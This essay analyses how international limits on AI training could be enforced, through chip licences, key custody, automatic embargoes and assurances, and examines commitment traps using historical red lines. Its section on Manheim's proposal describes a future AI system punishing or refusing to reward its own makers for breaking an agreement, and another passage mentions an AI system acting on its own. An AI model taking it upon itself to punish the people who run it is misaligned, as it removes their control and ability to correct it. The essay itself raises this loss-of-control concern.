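The chip counts operations but can't distinguish a forbidden training run from work for a bank's customers. People still have to judge whether a violation has occurred, and owners will lobby them at every renewal. The penalty therefore still requires a decision, though a less dramatic one. It is also poorly targeted against theft, because the chip can't detect stolen weights. The authority could stop renewing a suspected company's licences, but it would need outside evidence.

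The licence also has to expire quickly. A site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the strict cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in just over a day, so a week-long licence would allow a training run about six times the cap.

### The hardware and the law in 2026

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a quicker version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Its example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, enough to run a chip at 1.8 billion cycles a second for about six and a half days. At best, the scheme would be ready within 12 months, including for chips already sold, and sturdier hardware would follow in two to four years. More than two years later, no such system appears to be in general use.

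Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and rated on-chip metering, which licences of this kind depend on, as still needing research and development. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four. If work had begun when he wrote in April, licensed chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also describes proposals for hardware enforcement as mostly policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build. It favours chips that can slow down by degrees, which would allow a milder penalty than switching them off.

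Older chips would keep working without a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that their share of the world's computing power will fall as new chips replace them. If every new chip needed a licence and the total stock grew by half each year, unlicensed chips would make up about 20% of it after four years. But they would still include all of today's roughly 20 million chips, except those that had worn out, and a large forbidden training run needs only tens of thousands.

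American law is moving towards tracking chips rather than licensing their use. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but Eastland reported that it and two other chip measures would go into the annual defence bill. Smuggling is the main reason for the Act. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

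The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require exported chips to have some mechanism for checking for illegal diversion. Periodic audits would be enough, and the quoted passages don't require diverted chips to stop working. In the simple model, the Act would raise p, the chance of detection, but someone would still have to decide on a penalty.

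Even the feasibility of tracking chips is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the technical obstacle to tracking is smaller than the industry claims, though a chip that reports its location is much simpler than one that enforces a licence.

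### Who would hold the keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents through licensed chips, locates authority in the key that signs licences, and suggests that a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives could hold it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give a central authority control over renewals, so that it could pause AI development everywhere.

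If Washington alone held the key, foreign buyers would depend on its continued goodwill. If the United States and China shared the key and either signature were enough, each government would renew its own licences and neither could punish the other. If both signatures were required, each could stop the other's chips at any time, even if the other had fully complied. Adding a neutral third holder and requiring two of three signatures would avoid both problems, but the third party would decide every dispute between the two powers. The two governments might struggle to find anyone they both trusted with that role.

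The keys would also need very strong protection. Petrie notes that a thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, while an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. He recommends backups in several countries, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign a licence.

An ordinary false alarm would do less damage than a mistaken attack because the authority could restore the chips by signing again. But at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, stopping a site with 100,000 chips for one day would still cost $4.8 million, and the customers who relied on it would lose more. If the authority wrongly refused one in a thousand weekly renewals, an operator with 20 compliant sites would have about a 65% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown a year.

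Failures in the licensing system could be worse. The chips Petrie proposes lose their allowance when the power goes off, so a site recovering from a blackout would need new licences before it could restart. He suggests sending them by satellite or carrying them in on storage devices if the network is also down. He would also make licences last for days so that a broken connection didn't stop the chips at once, but longer licences give a violator more time.

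Buyers may look for chips without these risks. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He also says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He opposes new controls, and China would probably have supported its own chipmakers anyway. But his satellite example applies even more strongly to a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

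### A treaty clause that triggers an embargo

A treaty could instead stop chip sales automatically. The trigger would have to be hard to dispute, such as a country's refusal to admit inspectors within the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows. A trigger such as "seeking superintelligence" would bring back the argument that an automatic clause is meant to avoid. The draft itself leaves sanctions on members to its council, which decides by consensus.

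The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how to get round a veto. UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the council could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that such a clause still relies on governments to apply the penalty.

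| | Licence not renewed | Automatic chip embargo |
|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Chips already in use | New deliveries |
| Time before it hurts | Days | Months or years |
| Who could undermine it | Holders of the keys | Exporting countries and smugglers |
| Effect of a false alarm | Immediate loss of service | Small if the embargo ends quickly |
| New technology needed | Yes | No |

The embargo is the more practical of the two at present, and because it works slowly, mistakes are easier to correct. But it would not stop a training run on chips the violator already owned, and it would do little to a country that makes enough chips of its own.

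### Manheim's appeal to a future AI system

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (David Manheim, October 2026) proposes that the superintelligence itself could enforce an agreement on AI. Governments, companies and the public would declare that anyone who breaks the agreement should lose more than they gained. A future system would probably learn of this declaration from its training data. If the system was friendly, it could punish the people who broke the agreement to build it, or refuse to reward them. People who expected this would have less reason to build it.

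The proposed declaration would cost almost nothing and require no new institution. Manheim leaves the question of which acts to forbid to separate negotiations. He claims only that the declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally", and says it is certainly not enough to ensure safety.

The threat depends on the system's values. The system must care about broken agreements, not just know of them. It must regard this agreement as legitimate, even if its makers never accepted it, and be able and willing to act against those makers. Manheim argues that a system too badly aligned to care about treachery would also be dangerous to its makers, so they would be foolish to proceed.

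Manheim is too quick to dismiss a system that simply obeys its makers, accepting that it is possible but considering it untrustworthy and self-defeating for them. A government racing for superintelligence would probably disagree, because it wants obedience. It could train the system to dismiss the declaration as a rival's propaganda. If the builders thought there was only a 20% chance that the system would follow its own sense of fairness, and the declaration reduced their gain in that case by 60, their expected gain would fall by only 12.

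A friendly system might also see no point in punishment, because by the time it could act, the violation would be over and there might be no future violators to deter. This is Schelling's hard case again, with a machine in place of the government. It is easier to expect a friendly system to share the benefits of AI widely, because it would have other reasons to do so. But a builder who received only an equal share might still be better off than if nobody had built the system, so the declaration might not deter the builder without the prospect of punishment.

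The idea may suit theft slightly better, because owners could train the model to refuse to work for thieves before anyone steals it. A thief could still retrain it to comply. Owners might also hesitate to create systems that decide for themselves when the people running them deserve punishment, since this disposition could lead to a loss of control.

### Why compliance has to be safe

A threat needs both a believable penalty and a believable promise not to impose it on those who comply. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, quotes Schelling's point that the pain must "appear contingent" on the other side's behaviour. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* similarly holds that a believable promise depends on the enforcer's power and its reputation for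 restraint.

American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, according to three counts that Pauly cites. He also found 13 times as many threats as assurances in American national security strategies since 1987. These figures don't prove that a lack of assurances caused the failures, because governments tend to make threats in difficult cases. His stronger evidence comes from the records of four nuclear programmes.

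| What the target fears | Pauly's example | What the enforcer can do | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment over another dispute | South Africa expected sanctions over apartheid even if it gave way on nuclear weapons | Tie each penalty to one demand | Promise to lift training sanctions whatever happens over trade or Taiwan |
| Punishment by someone else | Iran began serious talks only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded | Show control over others who might punish | Settle in advance what Congress and allies will do |
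| Confessing to more than the enforcer knew | Iraq admitted only what it thought others had already discovered | Privately show the target what the enforcer knows | Tell the rival which hidden data centres intelligence services have found |

The remedies are difficult because an American president can't fully bind Congress, and naming a hidden data centre may expose the spy who found it. Past behaviour also matters. Any government asked to disarm knows that the United States and Britain persuaded Libya to abandon its nuclear programme in 2003, partly by sharing their intelligence, and that eight years later their air forces helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

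An AI limit adds a danger that has nothing to do with the enforcer's penalties. If a state gives up a training run while its rival continues, it may end up at the rival's mercy. Let d be its estimate of the chance of that, and D what it would lose. If completing its own run would protect it, and it would keep the gain even when punished, the condition for deterrence becomes

p × q × L > B + d × D.

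With B at 100 and a 0.3 chance of punishment, as in the earlier example, a penalty just over 333 is enough to deter the state when d is zero. If the state sees a 50% chance of losing 400 by holding back, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. The enforcer could avoid most of that increase by stopping at the same limit and letting the other side check that it has. MAIM could work this way too. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes it as a regime in which states limit their own AI development and threaten to sabotage their rivals.

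A leading state that won't stop could still try to reduce D. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, which could lower the risk of extreme preventive action against it. Sharing the benefits of AI might also help. But Barnett and Scher list both credible non-aggression and benefit sharing as open research questions, and the leading state would struggle to make such promises believable, as rising states usually do.

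Demanding less would make assurance easier. Pauly warns in a Toda Peace Institute policy brief on Korea that trying to compel an adversary to give something up can undermine efforts to deter it. Ordering a state to shut down a working cluster is such a demand, but a state told not to build a larger one only has to leave things as they are.

### What a threat without assurance provokes

A threatened state that sees no safety in compliance may continue its project but hide it better. Pauly recounts that Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, although the United States had offered no assurance. Severe threats can evidently achieve something without assurances. But the concession was partial, and the programme moved underground and into work that Iran could more easily deny. An AI developer could similarly divide its chips among ordinary-looking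 buildings, buy hardware that needs no foreign licence and stop publishing its research. Each of these steps would lower p and so weaken the next threat.

Hardening sites has a similar effect on sabotage. If a state moves its chips into tunnels or behind air defences, a mild attack no longer works. The enforcer, which may be alarmed by the protection itself, then has to choose between a severe attack and no attack.

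A threat of sabotage can also speed up the race it was meant to slow. A project that faces a 5% chance of successful sabotage each month has about a 60% chance of surviving ten months. Cutting the schedule to six months, for instance by skipping safety tests, would raise that to about 74%. The incentive to rush is stronger if the developer can no longer be attacked once it finishes. A promise to leave the project alone in return for testing and inspections would make the slower schedule safer, but only if the developer believed that the inspectors weren't choosing targets for sabotage.

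## After a violation: the pressure to carry out the threat

An enforcer threatens a penalty hoping never to impose it. Once a rival has started an unauthorised training run or stolen a model's weights, the enforcer must either impose the penalty, which may hurt the enforcer itself, or publicly back down.

### Three motives for punishing

A government in this position may want to stop the harm, for instance by halting the training run before it produces a model. It may want to discourage later violations by the same rival or by others. Or it may not want to be seen backing down.

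Of a government's reasons for carrying out a threat, only the wish to avoid backing down depends on having made one. A government that had never mentioned training runs would still want to stop a dangerous one, and punishing a thief discourages other thieves whether or not anyone warned them. So if declaring a penalty leads a government to do something it would otherwise have avoided, it is because the government doesn't want to back down.

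Leaders often blur these motives. A president who says national credibility is at stake may mean that rivals will grow bolder, which would hurt the whole country, or that voters will think him weak, which would mostly hurt him.

### When the penalty costs more than the violation

Suppose a forbidden training run would do the enforcer 60 units of harm if it finished. A strike on the data centre would prevent that harm, but the enforcer would lose 100 units through retaliation and reduced trade. Without a declared threat, it leaves the run alone and loses 60. Now suppose it has publicly promised to strike and would lose another 50 by backing down. Doing nothing would then mean losing 110, so it strikes and loses 100, which is 40 more than if it had never made the threat.

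The threat may still have been worth making, because it might have prevented the violation. Let v be the chance of a violation without the threat and w the chance with it. The enforcer expects to lose 60v without the threat and 100w with it, so the threat is worth making only if w is less than 0.6v, meaning that it cuts the chance of a violation by more than 40%. If the chance is 50% without the threat, it has to be below 30% with it. A threat that lowered the chance to 40% would make violations rarer but still raise the enforcer's expected loss from 30 to 40.

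The result depends on the cost of the strike:

| Cost of the strike | Without a threat | With a threat that costs 50 to abandon | Effect of the threat after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Strikes, loses 40 | Strikes, loses 40 | None |
| 100 | Does nothing, loses 60 | Strikes, loses 100 | 40 worse off |
| 150 | Does nothing, loses 60 | Does nothing, loses 110 | 50 worse off |

The commitment trap exists only when the enforcer's loss from striking is greater than the harm the strike prevents, but less than that harm plus the loss from backing down. Here, that means a loss from striking of between 60 and 110. If the loss is below 60, the enforcer would have struck anyway. If it is above 110, the threat is a bluff, and a rival that knows the figures will ignore it.

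It also matters who bears the loss of 50. If it stands for further violations by emboldened rivals, the country bears it, and striking is the country's best remaining choice. If it stands only for the leader's lost votes, the country would lose 60 if the leader backed down and 100 if the leader struck. The leader still strikes to protect their own position, and the country loses 40 more than if the leader had backed down.

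Once weights have been stolen, the enforcer has already lost the 60, and no penalty will recover it. The only remaining reasons to impose a penalty are to avoid the loss of 50 from backing down and to discourage later thefts. A strike would add a loss of 100, bringing the total to 160, compared with 110 for backing down, so even the public promise would not make the enforcer strike. Sanctions would add only 30, bringing the total to 90, so an enforcer that had promised sanctions would impose them. Without the promise, it would have done nothing and lost only 60. Promising sanctions is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of theft by more than a third.

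The value of discouraging later thefts could change this. Suppose the enforcer expects five more attempts, each of which would mean a loss of 60, and sanctions would lower the chance of each from 50% to 40%. Sanctions would then prevent an expected loss of 30, equal to the loss the enforcer takes by imposing them. If it expected more than five attempts, it would have reason to impose sanctions even without a promise, and there would be no trap. This motive is strong for a government that expects many thefts over many years, but weak in a race for superintelligence, where the loser may never get another chance to enforce anything.

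### Sagan's argument, and whether it applies to AI

In the 1990s, US officials hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, a policy they called "calculated ambiguity". In *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2000) described the commitment trap this created, in which a president whose threat had failed would feel compelled to carry it out. A deterrent threat, he wrote, "does not just reflect a commitment to retaliate; it creates a commitment". He thought rivals might well believe the hint for this reason, though other critics of the policy thought nobody would. Supporters assumed that a believable threat would never have to be carried out, which is true only if it deters every attack.

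Sagan lists five things that determine whether a rival believes a threat. The rival can judge most of them in advance, and a leader's words should not change that judgement, because everyone knows that leaders exaggerate. The exception is the cost of failing to follow through, which the threat itself creates. His list applies to AI roughly as follows:

| What credibility depends on | Forbidden training run | Stolen weights |
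|---|---|---|
| Interests at stake | Large if the enforcer thinks the model would be dangerous or decisive | Mostly lost already |
| Cost of the other side's retaliation | High against the United States or China, lower against a small state | The same |
| The leader's general reputation | Set by past conduct | The same |
| Legitimacy of the penalty | Weak for an attack, above all without a treaty | Stronger for sanctions, because theft is already a crime |
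| Cost of failing to follow through | Created by the threat, and high if the run is public | Created by the threat, but low if the theft stays secret |

Sagan's main evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. That September, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the Soviet Union had put them there, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. The Soviet government had decided to send the missiles before his warning, so the warning came too late to deter it, but Kennedy still felt bound by what he had said. He then made a larger threat, promising full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. An accidental launch, or even a false warning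 of one, could therefore have pushed him towards nuclear war.

Kennedy felt he had to respond, but he could still choose how. He ordered a naval blockade, although his staff had also drafted a speech announcing an air attack. Any president might have found missiles so close to Florida intolerable, even without an earlier warning.

Theft of weights fits Sagan's argument closely because the harm comes before the response, as it does with a chemical attack. A training run fits less well because the enforcer may have wanted to stop it anyway. Striking the United States or China could bring the enforcer so much harm that it would rather accept the embarrassment of backing down, and the threat would be a bluff. A government is more likely to fall into the trap if its threat would be painful but bearable to carry out, such as sanctions on a large trading partner or an attack on a country that can't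 hit back hard.

Sagan also describes how a believable threat can fail against a rational opponent. The threat may come too late, as it did in Cuba, and as it would if a government announced a limit after a rival's run had begun. The opponent may keep its violation small, or it may expect to escape identification, as most thieves of weights presumably do. A third party may frame the opponent, or someone may act without orders. A company could exceed a training limit without telling its government, or an AI system could act on its own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If a third party or a disobedient subordinate caused the violation, the enforcer would be under pressure to punish a government that had never chosen to defy it.

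A severe threat can make such accidents more likely. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam Hussein, fearing a nuclear strike on Baghdad in 1991, authorised a special missile unit to use chemical and biological weapons without further orders if the city was destroyed. An AI developer that feared sabotage might similarly keep copies of its weights at many sites and let more employees restart a run. That would protect its training but give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

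### Whether voters punish an empty threat

The trap depends on backing down being harmful to the leader who made the threat. Tomz (2007) tested this with survey experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president stayed out of the conflict. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion ended the same way in both versions, so any difference in opinion came from the broken threat. About half of those who read about the broken threat disapproved of the president, compared with a third of those who read that he stayed out, a gap of about 16 percentage points. Disapproval was higher if the president had escalated further before backing down.

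Party loyalty does not necessarily protect a leader who makes an empty threat. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for empty threats.

These results show that leaders lose approval by backing down, but not that they lose more than they would by going ahead. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2024) makes this criticism of Tomz's experiments and describes two large survey experiments that measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war. This is the right comparison for the trap, because a leader who would lose 16 points of approval by backing down and 20 by starting an unpopular conflict has no political reason to start it.

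Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that voters' reactions matter much in real crises. (Jack Snyder is not the Glenn Snyder who distinguished denial from punishment.) In crises since 1945, they found no clear case of a public that had opposed military action and then punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where voters did punish a leader, they had usually wanted force before the leader threatened it, so they may have been angry about the policy rather than the unfulfilled threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which Snyder and Borghard consider the clearest example of an ultimatum, Britain backed down and the public did not punish the government for bluffing.

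They offer several explanations. Leaders rarely commit themselves unambiguously. Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech. Authoritarian governments may not understand the mechanism well enough to be impressed by it. Voters also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat, which matters for the trap. Suppose that in the earlier example the leader would lose 45 merely for tolerating a forbidden run. The leader would then lose 105 by doing nothing, even without a threat, and so would strike anyway, under real pressure that the declaration had not caused.

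Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would be punished heavily for backing down avoid making threats they might not keep, so historians seldom see the punishment. Snyder and Borghard accept that this biases the record, but answer that leaders do sometimes break public threats, and that their voters' reactions are then visible. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the effect by drawing attention to a broken promise that the news might barely mention. This objection to surveys is particularly strong for AI. Few voters would notice that a rival had trained a model 10% above a limit measured in FLOP, though many would notice if a leader ignored the theft of a famous company's best model.

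*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters do value consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. The risk of punishment would then make a public promise to leave a complying rival alone more believable, just as it would a public threat.

### Whether rivals remember

A retreat might also damage the country's reputation abroad, though research by the political scientist Daryl Press suggests that the damage would be small. He studied how Nazi leaders in the 1930s, and American and British leaders facing Soviet challenges over Berlin, judged what their opponents would do. He found that they discussed the opponent's power and its interests in the dispute at hand, not whether it had backed down before. If Press is right, a country gains little by punishing a violation to protect its reputation.

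*What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) compares many disputes statistically and reaches the opposite conclusion. Countries that gave in to an opponent's demands were twice as likely to face another challenge as those that stood firm or fought. The effect was strongest for challenges from the same opponent, and it outlasted the leader who had backed down. The paper argues that Press missed this effect by focusing on what leaders say during a crisis, when they talk about newer information. It argues that past behaviour shapes their beliefs about an opponent's interests before the crisis begins. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister concluded from Britain's behaviour over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight.

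Their comparison can't fully separate reputation from weakness, because a country that gives in once may have a lasting weakness that invites the next challenge. But it covers far more cases than Press did, including disputes that never became the kind of crisis he studied. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* also reports growing agreement among scholars that states and leaders acquire reputations abroad. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a sceptic whom Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo criticised, accepted in a War on the Rocks reply that a state's record probably influences how others see it. She still rejected the simple rule that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

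Even if backing down doubles the chance of another violation, a penalty that badly hurts the enforcer may not be worth carrying out. Suppose the chance rises from 20% to 40%, and the enforcer would lose 60 from another violation. Backing down then raises its expected loss by 12, much less than the 50 it would lose by carrying out the penalty in the example. The enforcer would carry out the penalty only if it expected several more violations, or if its leader also feared losing support at home.

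Leaders may not make this calculation, however. In 1965, a US Defense Department memorandum attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Sagan notes that scholars disagree about whether presidents are wise to attach so much importance to reputation, but agree that they do. The trap depends on what a leader believes, so a government can fall into it even if its rivals would soon have forgotten the retreat. Leaders also differ in how much they care about reputation. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, President Carter resisted calls to fight for reputation, while President Clinton often invoked it in crises. A president who declares a red line on AI can't know how much reputation will matter to a successor who has to deal with a violation.

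The evidence suggests that declaring a penalty puts pressure on a government to carry it out, but probably not enough to make it start a ruinous war it would otherwise have avoided. The pressure is more likely to tip a close decision, especially when the violation is public and voters already want a tough response.

### Deciding before the run ends

States have a deadline for deciding whether to strike a forbidden training run, because a strike could prevent most of the harm only before the run finishes. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. Barnett adds that a developer could not prove to other states that it had deleted every copy.

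In the worked example, a strike prevents a loss of 60 if it comes the day before training finishes but little if it comes the day after, though it might still destroy chips that the rival needs to use the model widely. Once training has finished, the enforcer would be in the same position as after a theft, and would rather back down and lose 110 than strike and lose 160. A leader who delays too long may therefore no longer be under pressure to strike, because the violator already has the model.

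Suppose a run takes 120 days and the enforcer first suspects it on day 75. Confirming the suspicion takes 20 days, consulting allies takes 10, and the rival gets 14 days to explain itself. The enforcer then has one day left to act. If the suspicion arises ten days later, the enforcer has to skip a step and may well be tempted to skip the rival's explanation.

Uncertain evidence instead gives the enforcer a reason to do nothing. If the enforcer is only 50% sure that a run is forbidden, the expected harm from leaving it alone falls from 60 to 30. The leader can also say that the case is unproven, which might reduce the harm of backing down from 50 to 10. The total expected harm is then 40 for waiting and still 100 for striking, so the enforcer is no longer trapped into striking.

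A government that doesn't want to carry out its threat could find many excuses in a dispute over AI. The rival's chips might have been answering customers' questions, the training run might have stayed just under the limit, or the copied model might have come from distillation and not theft. Snyder and Borghard describe a common way to escape a commitment, which is to claim that the opponent's act was not the kind the threat covered. They also cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which the president lost far less public support for backing down when he could point to new information. The Reagan administration similarly dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there.

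The same uncertainty can also help a leader who wants to attack, because the rival can't easily prove its innocence before the supposed deadline. Barnett warns that nobody knows which run will produce a dangerous model, and that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. A leader who wants to avoid an attack could use this to justify waiting for better evidence, but an alarmed one could use it to justify striking at once. Time pressure is therefore most dangerous when the enforcer already fears the worst.

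### Would leaders who restrain themselves also enforce?

Barnett thinks a global limit on AI would probably need credible deterrence, and in extreme cases military force. Leaders might be unwilling to commit to that, but he argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limit on others. If so, they would want to act anyway, so the threat would be believable without special steps to bind them to it, and the commitment trap would hardly matter.

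He makes this argument in one sentence, without evidence. It is plausible for leaders who think any one run could kill everyone, since almost any penalty would do less harm than the disaster it prevented. It is less convincing for leaders with milder fears, because restraint and enforcement have different drawbacks and prevent different amounts of harm.

Suppose a government values avoiding an AI disaster at 1,000 and thinks an unlimited race carries a 10% risk of one. The expected loss from the race is 100, so the government accepts an agreement that sacrifices growth worth 30. Later, it discovers a single forbidden run abroad, which it thinks carries a 4% risk. Stopping the run is worth 40, but a strike would mean a loss of 100. The government was right to accept the agreement, but it would have reason to strike only if it put the risk from that run above 10%.

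The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also counts against the argument. Many of its members showed little interest when a state in another region broke the rules. Some had forgone nuclear weapons for reasons other than fear, such as the expense. Governments could likewise limit AI for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, and would then be reluctant to confront a violator. The leaders who signed an AI agreement might also have left office by the time anyone broke it. Those most afraid of an AI catastrophe might be the least willing to risk a nuclear one by attacking a nuclear power.

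Barnett's argument works better for moderate penalties. A government that has accepted large losses to limit its own AI companies would probably accept the smaller loss of ending chip sales to a violator. Barnett considers weak enforcement reversible, so a government that hesitated once could still act more firmly later. But he considers the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and a single failure to enforce might allow it.

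### Ways to lower the pressure

An enforcer can reduce the danger of the trap by designing the threat differently, though every method gives up some deterrence.

Sagan proposed that the United States threaten only what it would be willing to do. He wanted it to replace its nuclear hints with a clear promise of devastating conventional retaliation. He admitted that this would lose the extra deterrence of a commitment with more at stake. Graduated penalties apply the same idea to AI. An enforcer could suspend chip sales when a country refuses an inspection, add sanctions if the run continues, and consider sabotage only after that. If the enforcer loses 20 by suspending sales and the run still continues, its total loss is 80, compared with 110 for breaking its word. The threat then has to cut the chance of a violation by only 25% to be worthwhile, instead of more than 40%.

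Graduated penalties may fail to deter a violator that expects to face only the mildest one. If the forbidden run is worth 100 to the violator and a suspension would take away only 30, it will go ahead unless it believes that worse will follow. Each step also takes time, during which the run continues. Graduated penalties therefore suit theft better than a run that is nearly finished, because delay after a theft usually does less harm to the enforcer.

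A deliberately vague threat lets the enforcer decide later how to respond. In January 1991, President Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Bush had already decided not to use nuclear weapons, and the wording didn't commit him to using them. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons, but it ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields. Iraqi officials later said that fear of nuclear retaliation had restrained Iraq. Sagan points out that they had reasons to say so, and that Saddam may have been more afraid of losing power. He concludes that nobody knows whether the implied nuclear threat worked.

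Sagan also doubts that governments can stay vague. In 1998, the head of the US Strategic Command told reporters that "nuclear weapons will be used" against certain attackers, although the official policy left this open. A president may feel bound by such a statement if he thinks that allies and rivals took it seriously. Similarly, in 2026 the treasury secretary threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 after the White House had promised only to explore measures against distillation. Snyder and Borghard are more optimistic that vague threats let a government back down, but they recognise that a rival who foresees this has less reason to give way.

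A private threat avoids most of the political damage because voters don't hear about it. The rival can also stop a run without appearing to surrender, which may make it more willing to comply. But the enforcer can drop a private threat quietly, so the rival has less reason to believe it. A private threat may also become public. In 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker let Iraq's foreign minister think that a chemical attack might bring a nuclear response. Baker's and President Bush's memoirs later revealed that Bush had ruled this out. The bluff left Bush free to choose his response, but Sagan expects future presidents to make more explicit threats so that they don't seem to be bluffing again, and those threats would be harder to back out of.

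Covert action lets an enforcer stop a run without a public confrontation, which may make it easier for the rival not to retaliate. Secrecy is only a small drawback if the enforcer just wants to prevent harm. But voters who don't know about the sabotage will think the leader did nothing, so covert action can't fulfil a public promise. Like other secret penalties, it also does little to deter other violators, and revealing it brings the risks of an open attack. Covert action therefore works best for an enforcer that has made no public threat.

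An enforcer can also give the violator time to correct its behaviour before imposing a penalty. For example, it could promise sanctions on anyone still continuing a forbidden run 14 days after a warning. The violator could then stop and call the run a mistake, which the enforcer could present as a success. The delay makes false alarms less damaging too, because an innocent country has a chance to explain.

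The drawback is that everyone can commit one violation without penalty. At full rated speed, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in those 14 days, more than 100 times the strict cap in the MIRI draft. The enforcer would have to require the site to stop during the correction period and penalise a refusal immediately. A correction period is much less useful for theft because nobody can verify that the stolen weights have been deleted. The enforcer could still ask a company to withdraw a product built on them, and customers and inspectors can check whether it has.

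## What happened when earlier red lines were crossed

In disputes over chemical weapons, nuclear programmes and commercial hacking, governments have had to choose between carrying out a threat and backing down. Some imposed the penalty, while others accepted a substitute or did very little. A few attacked without first making a clear public threat, and these cases help separate the pressure to act that a declaration creates from the wish to stop the harm.

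### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said that moving or using large amounts of chemical weapons would cross a red line and change his calculations, but he did not name a penalty. A year later, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The US government blamed the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and estimated that the attack had killed more than 1,400 people, though other estimates were much lower.

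Obama prepared missile strikes on Syria. After Britain's Parliament voted against joining them, he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia proposed that Syria join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile in return for the United States holding off on the strikes. By June 2014, Syria had surrendered or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all that it had declared.

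The bargain over Syria's chemical weapons removed more of them than missiles could have, since bombing a store of nerve agent may release it. Obama escaped the commitment trap because the bargain served much of the threat's purpose, though critics often cite his red line as the classic empty threat. Syria kept some sarin, however, and could still own chlorine, which has many civilian uses. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015.

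In April 2017, a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. President Trump had drawn no red line of his own, and days earlier his officials had said removing Assad was no longer a priority. Three days after the attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the aircraft had flown from. Trump may have felt bound by Obama's old warning, but he had opposed acting on it in 2013, so he was more likely responding to the attack itself.

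In June 2017, the White House warned that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would "pay a heavy price" for another chemical attack. In April 2018, chlorine killed about 43 people in Douma, and a week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons. Known attacks then became much rarer, although the United States accused Syria of using chlorine again in 2019. The strikes may have helped, but Assad had by then retaken the suburbs of Damascus and had less use for such weapons.

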